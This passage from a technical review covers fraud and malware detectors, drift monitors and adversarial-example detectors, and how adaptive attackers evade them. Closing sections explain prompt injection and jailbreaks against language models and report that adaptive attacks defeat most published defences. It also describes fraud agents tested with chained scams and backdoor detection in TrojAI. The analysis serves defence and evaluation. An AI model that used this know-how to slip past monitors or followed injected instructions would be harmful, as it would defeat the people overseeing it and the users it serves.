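Overall, the agents resisted 60% of the main tasks and 37% of the chained ones, so spreading a fraud over many steps seems to help the caller. The type of fraud also matters. The agents resisted just 5 of 36 attempts to launder money through a customer's account, the worst result for any type. With 107 tasks, each overall score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is too wide to rank agents with similar scores. Two of the four models come from Google's cheaper Flash line, so the scores are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do.

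The other 35% to 50% of calls did not necessarily end in theft. To pass a task, an agent has to meet every requirement on a list, which can include recognising the warning sign and giving the right reason when it passes the call to a person. An agent that refused to move the money but gave the wrong reason would fail. The overall score therefore doesn't separate stopping a fraud from noticing it.

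Other features of the test may make the agents look better than they are. The grader, also GPT-5.4 Nano, judged only the transcript, and Pai and Xian warn that it can pass a conversation in which the agent did something unsafe. The agents in the table also received the relevant policy documents when these had been identified for a task. When Gemini 3.6 Flash had to find the policies itself, its score fell from 64.5% to 51.0%.

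These runs included no honest callers, so the false-alarm rate is unknown. An agent could raise its score by treating every customer with suspicion, but customers would soon complain to the bank.

### Evidence that builds up over several turns

Card-fraud systems total a card's recent activity to catch some payments that look harmless on their own. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to agents in *A Fraud-Detection-Inspired Framework for LLM Agents Security*. Their detector calculates 42 features from the conversation so far, such as how many risky tools the agent has used recently and whether it is about to email someone new. A tree ensemble turns these into a risk score before the agent acts.

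The attacks in the study involve data theft, not bank fraud. All the conversations are synthetic, and Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 from templates. In the simplest type of attack, the agent reads a sensitive file in one turn and emails it to an outsider in the next. The longest attacks take four turns and begin with harmless requests.

The researchers tested each detector at several points in every conversation. They report F1, which combines precision with the detection rate.

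| Detector | Precision | Detection rate (points in hostile conversations) | F1 | Attacks stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one turn | 1.00 | 15% | 0.26 | 15% |
| Keyword filter | 1.00 | 25% | 0.40 | 68% |
| Classifier that reads three turns | 0.99 | 55% | 0.71 | 77% |
| Yu and colleagues' detector | 0.90 | 66% | 0.76 | 92% |

The weak result for single turns follows partly from the study's design. As Yu and colleagues acknowledge, they built the attacks to spread the evidence over several turns. They also labelled every point in a hostile conversation as hostile, including an opening request that an honest user might make. No detector could reliably flag those early points without flagging honest users too.

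The single-turn classifier also had an AUC of 0.85, well above chance, so it ranked hostile points fairly well. Its threshold was so high that it almost never raised a false alarm. A lower threshold would have caught more attacks, with some loss of precision. The simple keyword filter stopped 68% of attacks, so many of them contained something suspicious in a single turn, such as the name of a sensitive file.

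The best detector also has an advantage, because some of its features closely match the attacks. One feature counts the turns between reading a sensitive file and sending something outside, the two steps of the simplest attack. An attacker who knew about this feature could read the file in one session and send it in another, because the detector looks at only one session at a time. Yu and colleagues leave adaptive attackers to future work.

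False alarms would also be a bigger problem outside the experiment. Half of the test conversations were hostile. If half of the points at which the detector made a decision were hostile too, a precision of 0.90 means that it flagged about 7% of the honest points. In a service where one conversation in a thousand is hostile, nearly all of its alarms would be false.

### Whether real fraudsters do this

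Researchers designed and carried out nearly all of the attacks in this section. In "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" (2023), Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and universities argued that such work has drifted away from what criminals do. A gradient measures how a small change in each input would affect a model's output, and many attack algorithms depend on it. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese's group could not identify any real attacker who had computed one.

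Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeated the objection for network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't see a deployed model's gradients, and such systems aren't built to answer their queries. The paper cites Apruzzese's view that the most practical attacks are simple changes made with no knowledge of the model. Some supposed real-world cases are also weaker evidence than they appear. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed published examples and noted that academics had carried out some of them without malice, even against live systems. The six frauds that Cartella and colleagues got accepted belong in this category.

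Trial and error, the usual suggestion for attacking without gradients, works against some fraud models but not others. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. That is realistic for malware, since someone with a copy of the detector can test thousands of files in private. For card fraud, the best evidence is the program by Lunghi and colleagues, which defeated a neural network by learning only whether payments were accepted or declined. But it did little better than random guessing against a random forest, and every guess was a real payment.

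Evidence from actual fraudsters is scarce, and the best of it comes from Taobao. Guo and colleagues reproduce part of a real script from a service that sells fake purchases. The script scrolls through lists of products, and sometimes opens an unrelated item and goes back, before visiting the product it is promoting. Other services hire people to chat with the seller before they buy. These fraudsters were imitating honest shoppers to get past the detector, though nothing suggests they chose their clicks with an algorithm.

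In 66.8% of the fraudulent purchases, the buyer's account had no recorded interactions in the past month, which Taobao's experts attributed to cheap and simple bots. Similarly, Lunghi and colleagues cite earlier research in which most card thieves' first purchase with a newly stolen card seemed unaffected by how the owner normally used it.

Fraudsters have little reason to disguise their transactions while simple methods still work. Even a fairly good model misses some ordinary frauds. Lunghi's random forest misses 18% of them, and a thief with many cards can profit from those. If banks catch more of the simple frauds, fraudsters have more reason to use disguise.

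The Taobao figures also include only purchases labelled as fraud. A purchase disguised well enough to fool both the detector and whoever checked the labels would count as honest, so the true share of fraudsters who use no disguise could be lower than two-thirds.

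## Drift monitors and the changes they miss

A disguised fraud that a classifier scores as genuine may still change the bank's data. If fraudsters switch from payments that score high to payments that score low, the distribution of scores shifts. A drift monitor, which compares distributions over time, can look for this shift before the labels arrive.

### Three kinds of drift

Let *X* stand for a payment's features and *Y* for the right answer, fraud or genuine. Input drift is a change in P(*X*), the distribution of the features. Before Christmas, for example, customers spend more, but a purchase of a given size may be no more suspicious than in October.

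Concept drift is a change in P(*Y*|*X*), the probability of fraud for a payment with given features. If a gang starts buying gift cards at night, the fraud rate among night-time gift-card purchases might rise from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) calls this "real" drift, because it affects the predictions a model should make, and calls a change in the inputs alone "virtual" drift.

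The class shares, P(*Y*), can also drift. After thieves steal a retailer's card numbers, a larger proportion of all payments may be fraudulent.

These changes often happen together, because the inputs are a mixture of the two classes:

P(*X*) = P(fraud) P(*X*|fraud) + P(genuine) P(*X*|genuine)

*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) studies the case where how common each class is changes, but the data within each class look the same as before. In a dengue outbreak, for example, more patients have the disease, but dengue patients' temperatures and white-cell counts follow the same pattern as before. A clinic could notice the outbreak from these measurements alone, because more of them would look like dengue.

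Evasion changes P(*X*|fraud) instead. The kinds of payment fraudsters adopt become riskier and the kinds they abandon become safer, which is concept drift. The inputs also shift, but only slightly if fraud is rare.

### Measuring a shift

Banks commonly measure drift with the Population Stability Index (PSI). They sort the scores, or the values of one feature, into bins and compare each bin's current share of payments, *p*ⱼ, with its share in a reference period, *q*ⱼ:

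PSI = Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) ln(*p*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ)

PSI is zero if all the shares are unchanged and positive otherwise. *Metric Hub* (2026), a collection of data-quality measures for medical AI, describes it as the sum of the Kullback-Leibler divergences in each direction between the two distributions.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic doesn't need bins. If *F*(*s*) is the share of payments with a score of *s* or less, the statistic is the largest gap between the current and reference versions of *F*:

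*D* = maxₛ |*F*ₙₒᵥ(*s*) − *F*ᵣₑf(*s*)|

In financial services, the usual alarm threshold for PSI is 0.2, according to Solozobov. Some banks use 0.25, a threshold that du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues attribute to an earlier author, Lewis, in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023). Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues call such limits arbitrary constants in *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023). US regulators leave the choice to the banks. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, introduces guidance that covers monitoring but contains no prescriptive requirements.

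Banks could use a significance test instead, but it would raise alarms too often. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a lender whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are now 50.5% male. With 100,000 customers, a KS test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed, with a *p*-value of 0.15%, while the PSI is 0.0001. Few lenders would want to rebuild a model over half a percentage point. Large lenders may score millions of customers a month, which makes the test even more sensitive.

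*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) derives a standard error for PSI so that banks can set an alarm line with a known false-alarm rate. The standard error accounts for chance but not for real changes among honest customers. Suppose a bank sorts a day's 70,000 payments into ten bins. If its customers behaved exactly as before, chance would push PSI above 0.00024 on only one day in twenty. The customary alarm line is more than 800 times as high, so nearly all of its tolerance is for real change.

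### A fraud wave with a PSI of 0.0035

Suppose the top score bin holds 1% of a bank's payments and the lowest bin holds 50%, and half the payments in the top bin are fraudulent. Fraudsters then find a way to disguise those fraudulent payments so that they all score in the lowest bin.

| Score bin | Share before | Share after | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 50% | 50.5% | 0.00005 |
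| All middle bins | 49% | 49% | 0 |
| Top | 1% | 0.5% | 0.00347 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.0035 |

The bank no longer catches any of these frauds, yet PSI is only 1/57 of the alarm threshold. PSI stays low because only one payment in 200 has moved, and PSI multiplies each bin's logarithm by the share of payments that entered or left it. Equal-sized bins, which are common in credit scoring, would lower PSI further. With ten of them, the top bin would shrink from 10% to 9.5% of payments, and PSI would be about 0.0005.

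The KS statistic is 0.005, or half a percentage point, as in the lender's example. For 100,000 payments, a KS test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm above about 0.0043, so it would probably detect the disguise. It would also react to any equally small change in what honest customers buy.

Lowering the PSI threshold would cause the same problem. Solozobov compared five months of online payments with the month before them, and the monitoring results imply a score PSI of about 0.07 to 0.12 without any added drift. Those values are 20 to 35 times the PSI of the fraud wave. A monitor that compares shorter periods, as Pinto and colleagues' does, might have less ordinary variation, but that variation would have to be far smaller for a lower threshold to work.

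A monitor of the top bin alone would do much better, because that bin has lost half its payments. If its normal share is known to be exactly 1%, about 2,000 payments are enough to detect the drop 80% of the time with a 5% false-alarm rate. A bank with 70,000 payments a day would process that many in less than an hour. One of the measures that du Pisanie and colleagues review works similarly. It takes the largest relative change in any bin, which here is 50% in the top bin, compared with 1% in the lowest. They warn that this measure reacts easily to changes in small bins, so it would probably give more false alarms.

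The normal share of the top bin is hard to know, since fraud comes and goes. A fall could also mean that the fraudsters had left. The top bin would then shrink to about 0.5% as well, and investigators would also stop finding fraud in it. The scores would differ only in the lowest bin, which would hold 50.25% of payments instead of 50.5%. Telling the two cases apart would take about 250,000 payments, and the honest share of the lowest bin would have to stay constant to well within a quarter of a percentage point. Otherwise the bank would have to wait for cardholders to report the missing money.

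### Why inputs alone may not be enough

Some changes are impossible to detect from inputs, however many payments the bank collects. Suppose P(*Y*|*X*) changes while P(*X*) stays the same. Let *T* be any alarm rule that uses only the features of *n* independent payments, with *T* = 1 for an alarm and 0 otherwise. The probability of an alarm is

P(alarm) = Σ *T*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) P(*x*₁) ⋯ P(*x*ₙ)

where the sum covers all possible sets of features. P(*Y*|*X*) does not appear in it, so the probability is the same before and after the change. The detection rate therefore equals the false-alarm rate, and the monitor is no better than a random alarm. Monitoring the model's scores doesn't help, because an unchanged model calculates them from *X*. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes the same argument and describes the limit as mathematical,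 not a fault in the engineering.

The condition is strict. If fraudsters change their payments so that frauds as a group have different features, the mixture formula implies that P(*X*) changes too, unless honest customers' payments also change in a way that exactly cancels the effect.

Real evasion should therefore usually leave a small trace in the full set of inputs. If fraud makes up 0.5% of payments and only the fraudsters change, the share of payments with any given property can move by at most half a percentage point. The disguise in the example moves the scores by exactly that much. In practice, the small size of the trace is a more common obstacle for a bank than the impossibility proof.

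### Solozobov's 100% and 0%

Solozobov divided the set of about 590,000 payments into six 30-day periods, trained a simple model on the first, and used label-free monitors to track the model's scores, its uncertainty and 52 input features over the other five. In one test, Solozobov added random noise to three features, increasing it from 0.3 to 2 standard deviations over the five periods. The monitors detected the change in all five periods. They also detected changes in all five when Solozobov combined noisy features with altered labels, but in none when only the labels changed.

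The zero follows from the test's design. Solozobov relabelled a growing share of the frauds as legitimate, until the recorded fraud rate had fallen to 0.2%, but left every feature unchanged. The monitors received the same data as in the undisturbed version, so their readings had to be identical. The test illustrates the impossibility proof but adds no evidence about how often monitors miss real attacks.

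This test, which Solozobov describes as a simulation of evasion, involved no payments disguised to get past the model. If anything, the relabelling resembles a world where payments that used to be fraudulent are now innocent. That would mainly cause more false alarms, whereas successful evasion causes more missed fraud.

The 100% detection rate relies on a comparison that a real bank could not make. A period counted as detected if its overall monitoring score was more than 0.05 below the score for the same period without the added drift, and a bank has no undisturbed copy of the month. It would probably have noticed this drift anyway, because the PSI of the inputs rose to between 12.9 and 15.1, compared with an implied maximum of about 0.23 in the undisturbed periods. A fraudster who changed one payment in 200 would not cause such an obvious shift.

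### Patterns between features and between weeks

Monitors that check one feature at a time, as many do, can also miss changes in the inputs themselves. Suppose half of all payments are large, and half of payments are made at night regardless of size. If every large payment then moved to the night and every small one to the day, half would still be large and half would still be made at night. Separate KS tests on amount and time would detect no change, even though a payment's size would now determine whether it was made at night.

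A monitor can also miss changes because of the periods it compares. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) proved that a monitor comparing two neighbouring periods of equal length cannot detect a pattern that repeats exactly once per period. For example, if fraudsters struck every Saturday, a monitor comparing one week with the next would miss the fraud because both weeks would contain the same mixture of payments. An additional monitor that compares single days would detect it.

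Missing a repeating pattern can be useful when the pattern is harmless. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand changes at weekends. Comparing single days mostly detected the weekends, while comparing whole weeks mainly detected the leak.

### Monitors that count errors

A monitor that receives the right answers can detect concept drift directly from a rise in the model's errors. *Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (Nwokoye, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) used three such monitors with models that detect intrusions in networks of connected devices. The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks the error rate. The Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) tracks the number of cases between errors, which helps with gradual changes. Adaptive Windowing (ADWIN) compares older and newer results within a window whose length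 it adjusts.

The models were streaming classifiers, which update after every record. The attack changed one numerical feature at a time and kept a change only if it produced a wrong prediction. It reduced the accuracy of one ensemble of decision trees, Leveraging Bagging, from 99.6% to 83.4%. After adversarial training, accuracy under attack was 98.5%.

Allowing more changes did not make the attack stronger, because the search never combined changes that were useless on their own. The researchers also tested the attack on the models' training records. A better attack on new records could do more damage.

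Adversarial training also changed the number of drift alarms, but in no consistent direction. With Leveraging Bagging, the number of alarms fell from ten to seven for EDDM and also fell for ADWIN, but rose for DDM. Nwokoye and colleagues caution against treating fewer alarms as a sign of better adaptation, because the model with fewer EDDM alarms was also less accurate and less steady on the ordinary stream.

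The team ran the drift monitors on unaltered records and tested the attack separately, after training had finished, so none of these alarms was a response to an attack. The study therefore gives no detection rate for manipulation.

A rough calculation suggests how quickly an error monitor could have detected the attack. If the attacker altered every record, the error rate of Leveraging Bagging would jump from 0.4% to 16.6%, and the monitor would detect the change within a few dozen records. If the attacker altered only one record in 100, the error rate would rise to about 0.56%. Detecting that rise 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate, would take about 11,000 labelled records, even if the normal error rate never changed.

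Monitors that rely on labels also have to wait for them to arrive. In an experiment in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, delaying labels by 10,000 cases postponed the drift alarms by about the same number. A bank that handles 70,000 payments a day and gets its labels a month late would process about two million payments before the errors became visible.

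### Malware that keeps the drift signal small

Engineers designed most drift monitors to detect unintended changes. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) notes that these monitors treat drift as unrelated to the classifier, whereas attackers choose their changes in response to the classifier. It warns that attackers can also manipulate the drift monitor.

Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, tested whether an attacker can evade a classifier while keeping the drift signal low. They used a public collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows files, each described by 2,381 features. Their classifier was a neural network with over 95% accuracy, and the simulated attacker had full access to it.

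The attack looks for altered features that minimise

*L* = *L*ₑᵥₐdₑ + *αR*

The first term is small when the classifier labels the file harmless. The second, weighted by *α*, penalizes differences from the original malware. Acharya and Zhang tried three penalties. One measures the ordinary distance between a file's old and new features, and another uses a Kullback-Leibler divergence between them. The third, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares the whole batch of altered files with the whole batch of originals. A budget also limits how many standard deviations each feature can move.

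They then calculated PSI between the classifier's scores for the original and altered malware. The table lists each PSI beside the attack success rate, the share of altered malware that the classifier labeled harmless.

| Penalty | Budget per feature | Attack success rate | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.0005 | 3.1% | 0.0001 |
| None | 0.0005 | 3.1% | 0.0025 |
| Distance | 0.2 | 3.5% | 0.090 |
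| None | 0.005 | 3.1% | 0.103 |
| None | 0.02 | 5.2% | 0.175 |
| MMD, stopped after 10 steps | 0.2 | 19.9% | 0.200 |
| None | 0.05 | 22.4% | 0.328 |
| MMD, 100 steps | 0.2 | 94.9% | 0.333 |
| None | 0.1 | 72.0% | 0.511 |

The least noticeable attacks succeeded only about 3% of the time, and most of those successes may be malware that the classifier would have missed anyway. Acharya and Zhang don't report how much it missed before the attack, but without a penalty, increasing the budget tenfold left the success rate at 3.1%. The increase also raised PSI from 0.0025 to 0.103, which made the attacker easier to notice.

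At a population stability index (PSI) of 0.2, the usual alarm threshold, the best attack got about one file in five past the classifier. Higher success rates came with a PSI well above the threshold. In this experiment, an attacker would have had to give up most of the possible gain to avoid setting off a PSI monitor.

The paper's conclusion that the MMD penalty makes attacks more detectable holds only for the smallest budget. With a budget of 0.1, the MMD attack succeeded 58.5% of the time with a PSI of 0.299, while the attack with the Kullback-Leibler penalty succeeded 52.7% of the time with a PSI of 0.378. A penalty on the whole batch may suit an attacker better because it lets individual files change a lot as long as the group still looks similar.

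The comparison also makes the monitor look stronger than it would be in practice, because the comparison includes only malware. A real monitor would receive mostly harmless files. Suppose malware makes up 1% of all files and fills the top score bin by itself, while half of all files are in the lowest bin. If 72% of the malware moved to the lowest bin, PSI for all files would be about 0.009, less than a twentieth of the alarm line. To get results like those in the table, the defender would first have to separate the malware from the other files, which is what the classifier is meant to do.

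However, the attacker had unusual advantages. Acharya and Zhang altered the numbers that describe a file without building working malware to match, and many of the combinations might be impossible in a real program.

### Evading a classifier and a drift detector together

Other drift detectors judge each case separately and pass the most unusual ones to human analysts. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) attacked two such detectors together with a malware classifier. An attack succeeded only if the classifier labeled the file harmless and the detector did not rank it among the 500 most unusual.

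This attacker was more realistic than Acharya and Zhang's. It had access to 10% of the original training files and practised on substitute models. It could increase feature values, for example by making a file larger, but could not decrease them, since that might break the program. In the Windows collection, which Acharya and Zhang also used, only 17 of the 2,381 features were safe to change. The team also used a collection of Android apps with 16,978 on-or-off features.

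Larger changes worked better against the classifier alone. With each Windows feature scaled from 0 to 1, attacks succeeded 78% of the time when changes were limited to 0.25 and 100% of the time when the limit was 0.75. Increasing an already large change could make the attack less successful against the classifier and a detector called CADE together.

CADE uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each file into a short list of numbers and learns to reconstruct the file from it. Training also pushes harmless and malicious files apart in the compressed form. CADE then measures a file's distance *d* from the centre of each class and calculates

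*A* = |*d* − *d*ₘ| / (*b* *d*ₘ)

where *d*ₘ is the median distance for that class's training files and *b* is a constant. A file is unusual if *A* is high for both classes. Very large feature values may convince the classifier that a file is harmless, but they also make the file unlike any harmless file in the training data.

The other detector, Transcendent, was easier to evade with large changes. It measures how far a file is from the boundary between the two classes, so a file far on the harmless side can count as typical even if it resembles no real harmless file. In the Windows tests, the attack succeeded much more often when Transcendent took its measurements from an ordinary classifier instead of an autoencoder. A defender would therefore do better with a detector that measures something different from what the classifier measures.

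Yang and colleagues found a similar effect with poisoning, where the attacker added a hidden pattern to harmless files that the defender then used for retraining. In the Windows tests, 100 such files were enough for a 100% success rate against the classifier alone. Against the combined system, adding more poisoned files sometimes reduced the success rate. They explain that the autoencoder has to keep the poisoned files distinct to reconstruct them, and runs out of room near the centre of the harmless class.

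This protection depended on the size of the autoencoder. In one small version, the average anomaly score of malware with the hidden pattern rose from 504 to 1,016 as the number of poisoned files grew from 100 to 1,000. In a larger version, the score stayed at about 15.

Analysts who inspect 500 files would examine 8% of the 6,212 Windows files or 12% of the 4,103 Android apps in the test months. That is generous compared with the simulated bank in Carminati and colleagues' study, which checked 1% of transfers. With fewer inspections, an altered file could be more unusual and still escape inspection.

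The researchers also set the cut-off using the ordinary files from that month, so one altered file could not displace another from the 500 places. An attacker who sent several thousand altered files at once could overwhelm the analysts, although that many might set off a monitor of the whole stream.

Most of the tests changed every malicious file in the same way, which would give a defender a pattern to look for. But the team got similar results when it calculated a separate change for each file, so an attacker could avoid leaving that pattern.

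## Detectors of manipulated inputs and attackers who adapt

Unlike drift monitors, which react to any change in the data, some detectors look specifically for manipulated inputs. Their designers hope that an input altered to fool a model differs statistically from ordinary ones, even when a person can't see the difference. Researchers have mostly tested this idea on images, because an attacker can change every pixel a little without changing what the picture shows.

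*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) argued that manipulated images must have a different distribution from the training data, and that a suitable test will find the difference if it gets enough images. A classifier learns from its training data roughly what each class looks like. If manipulated images of the digit 3 had the same distribution as the 3s in the training data, the classifier would recognise them, but it misclassifies them.

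The argument doesn't establish how many images are enough. It also doesn't help much with a single input, because classifiers misclassify unmanipulated inputs too.

### Testing inputs in batches

Grosse and colleagues chose a test that compares a batch of suspicious inputs with a batch of unmanipulated ones. It measures the distance between the batches with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Acharya and Zhang later used in their malware attack. The test uses random resampling to estimate how large the distance could be by chance, and raises an alarm if the measured distance is larger than about 95% of the resampled distances.

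Each test ran 200 times, and a manipulation counted as confidently detected only if every run raised an alarm. For most attacks on handwritten digits, Android apps and medical data, 50 manipulated inputs were enough. An attack that altered about 20 pixels per digit took 100 images to detect. Another, which altered one pixel on average, escaped detection even with 500.

Those batches contained nothing but manipulated inputs. When Grosse and colleagues mixed in honest ones, the test became less confident. The definition of MMD gives a rough idea of how quickly this happens. If *P* is the distribution of honest inputs, *Q* that of manipulated ones and π the manipulated share of the batch, then

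MMD(*P*, (1 − π)*P* + π*Q*) = π MMD(*P*, *Q*)

The distance shrinks in proportion to π, so the number of inputs needed grows as 1/π². A test that needs 50 inputs when all are manipulated would need about 5,000 if one in ten were. It would need two million if one in 200 were, as in the fraud wave that barely moved the Population Stability Index. A bank with 70,000 payments a day would take about a month to collect that many, and its honest customers would have to behave the same way throughout.

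A batch test also can't identify which inputs an attacker altered. To detect individual inputs, Grosse and colleagues retrained the classifier with an extra class for manipulated ones. On images of digits, this method caught between 84% and nearly 100% of manipulated images, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 0.5% of unaltered ones. It didn't always detect attacks it hadn't been trained on. A model trained on the cruder of two attacks caught fewer than 10% of images from the other, although training on the subtler attack did help against the cruder one.

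### Adding noise to an image

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, looked for signs of manipulation in the model's scores instead of in the image. Suppose an attacker alters a photo of a cat so that a classifier labels it a dog. The altered photo often sits in a small region of images that the classifier labels "dog", surrounded by images it would label "cat". Random noise tends to push the photo out of that region, so the cat score rises relative to the dog score. Noise usually has no such consistent effect on an unaltered photo of a dog.

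For an image *x* that the classifier labels *y*, the test calculates the average shift towards every other class *z*:

*g*(*z*) = average over noise η of [*f*(*z*, *x* + η) − *f*(*y*, *x* + η)] − [*f*(*z*, *x*) − *f*(*y*, *x*)]

Here *f*(*z*, *x*) is the classifier's score for class *z*. Noise also shifts the scores of unmanipulated images slightly, so the test subtracts the average of those shifts and divides by their standard deviation. It flags an image if the result exceeds a threshold for any class.

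On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos of ten kinds of object, the test caught 99% of manipulated images with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The method also uses the class with the rising score to infer the right answer, and it correctly classified 92% of the manipulated images. Roth and colleagues reported that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it.

### Imitating honest scores

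An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it. Roth and colleagues had considered one who looks for changes that still cause misclassification after noise is added. In the same year, Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) tried a different attack in *Are Odds Really Odd?* Their attacker has full access to the classifier and knows the average scores of unmanipulated images in the target class, with and without noise. The attacker alters an image so that its scores resemble those averages, without changing any pixel by more than about 3% of its range.

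At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test caught 99.9% of manipulated images when the attacker ignored the detector, but 2.2% when the attacker imitated the scores of unmanipulated images.

The second figure is lower than the false-alarm rate, so the test flagged unmanipulated images more often than manipulated ones. The attacker aims for the average, while unmanipulated images vary around it. Baruch and colleagues' malicious training updates looked typical for a similar reason. Loosening the threshold to flag more images would probably add more false alarms than detections.

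Roth and colleagues had proposed a much weaker attack against their own test, which still caught 49% of that attack's images in the same experiment. Their claim of robustness therefore depended on which adaptive attack they tried.

Hosseini and colleagues then trained a new detector on the imitations, and it caught 62.7% of them. An attacker who targeted the new detector reduced that to 1.7%. After many rounds of attack and retraining, the final detector caught only 2.9%. The team concluded that honest and manipulated scores are not fundamentally distinguishable. Their experiments support this for one network and one collection of photos but don't prove it in general.

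*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) describes another successful attack on Roth's test. The researchers who carried out the attack blamed the common misconception that a test built for certain manipulated inputs will work for all of them.

### Ten detectors that failed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors from seven papers, including both of those proposed by Grosse et al. They considered three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows how the defender trained it but has no access to the finished detector, and one who knows everything about it.

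The outlier class caught 98.5% of manipulated digits from an attacker who was unaware of it. An attacker with full knowledge succeeded every time, and needed to change the images only 10% more than without the detector. Keeping the detector's details secret hardly helped, since an attacker who trained a copy on separate data succeeded 98% of the time. That attacker had half of the original training set, however, and a fraudster would rarely have as much data.

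Some detectors failed before the attacker adapted. Grosse's batch test missed a set of 100 digits altered by a stronger attack than those it had been tested on before, and it missed a set of 10,000 altered CIFAR-10 photos. Another detector, which reads the network's inner layers, caught 99% of images from simple attacks but 81% of those from the stronger attack, where its false-alarm rate was 28%.

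One apparent sign of manipulation was an artifact of the digit dataset. Its images have blank borders, where typical attacks leave faint marks. A detector based on principal components picked up these marks, but an attacker could avoid making them by leaving the border unchanged. On photos, which have no blank border, the difference between clean and manipulated images disappeared.

The most successful detector ran the network repeatedly with different parts randomly switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. It looked fairly robust after Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, when it still caught 60% of the images, but their second attack succeeded 98% of the time. That attack had to change photos about five times as much as it would have without the detector, though people still couldn't see the changes.

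Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a detector should test it against an attacker who knows about it and report the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

### What a robust detector would imply

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting manipulated images and classifying them correctly are closely linked tasks, although detection seems easier because the detector only has to reject the image.

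Suppose a detector is robust for an honest image *x* up to a distance ε. It accepts *x* and labels it correctly, and it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Anyone who has this detector can build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2. Given an altered image *x̂*, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on *x̂*. If the detector accepts the image, use its label.
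2. If the detector rejects it, search all images within ε/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

The search can't fail, because the original image *x* is within ε/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. The search might find a different image *x′* first, but that image can't be far from the original:

*d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x̂*) + *d*(*x̂*, *x′*) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector accepts *x′*, which is within ε of *x*, so the label for *x′* must be right. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

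Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. One detector's reported results implied a classifier that would classify 75% of photos correctly under changes of up to 1.45 units, while the best existing classifier reached 30%. The results for 12 of 14 detectors implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. None of the papers had claimed such robustness, and most had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks, so the most likely explanation is that the detectors were weaker than they seemed.

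A detector can pass this check and still fail. Roth's test was not among the 12, because its results implied an accuracy of at least 66%, below the 79% that the best classifier had already reached, but Hosseini and colleagues had bypassed it.

The search in the second step could take an impossibly long time for a neural network, so the theorem doesn't rule out a fast detector that is better than any fast classifier. Tramèr responds that the construction needs no more training data than the detector did, and that a lack of data seems to hold back robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. The second claim is a judgement about the state of research and isn't part of the proof.

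The proof also assumes an attacker who can find any weakness within the allowed distance. A detector that such an attacker can beat may still stop attackers with less knowledge. The distance must satisfy the triangle inequality used above, and the usual measure for a patch stuck onto an image does not. The theorem covers only detectors that judge each input on its own, so it does not limit what a bank can detect by phoning the cardholder or comparing a payment with thousands of others.

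### Instructions hidden in text

Prompt injection is a similar problem for language models. An attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model may then follow them instead of the user's instructions. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get an answer that the developer has forbidden.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 recent defences against these attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. These figures cover several kinds of defence and are not detection rates. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be defeated, not how hard that would be.

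The results are a reason to be cautious about detectors tested only against fixed attacks, such as the one Yu and colleagues built for AI agents. However, it isn't always easy for attackers to adapt, as Yang and colleagues found when they tried to fool a malware classifier and a drift detector at the same time.

### Searching whole models for backdoors

A defender can also examine the model itself for tampering. The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its final results. In each round, the organisers trained a set of models and planted backdoors in some of them. Research teams then submitted programs that estimated how likely each model was to contain a backdoor. The programme's detection rates therefore refer to models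 rather than inputs.

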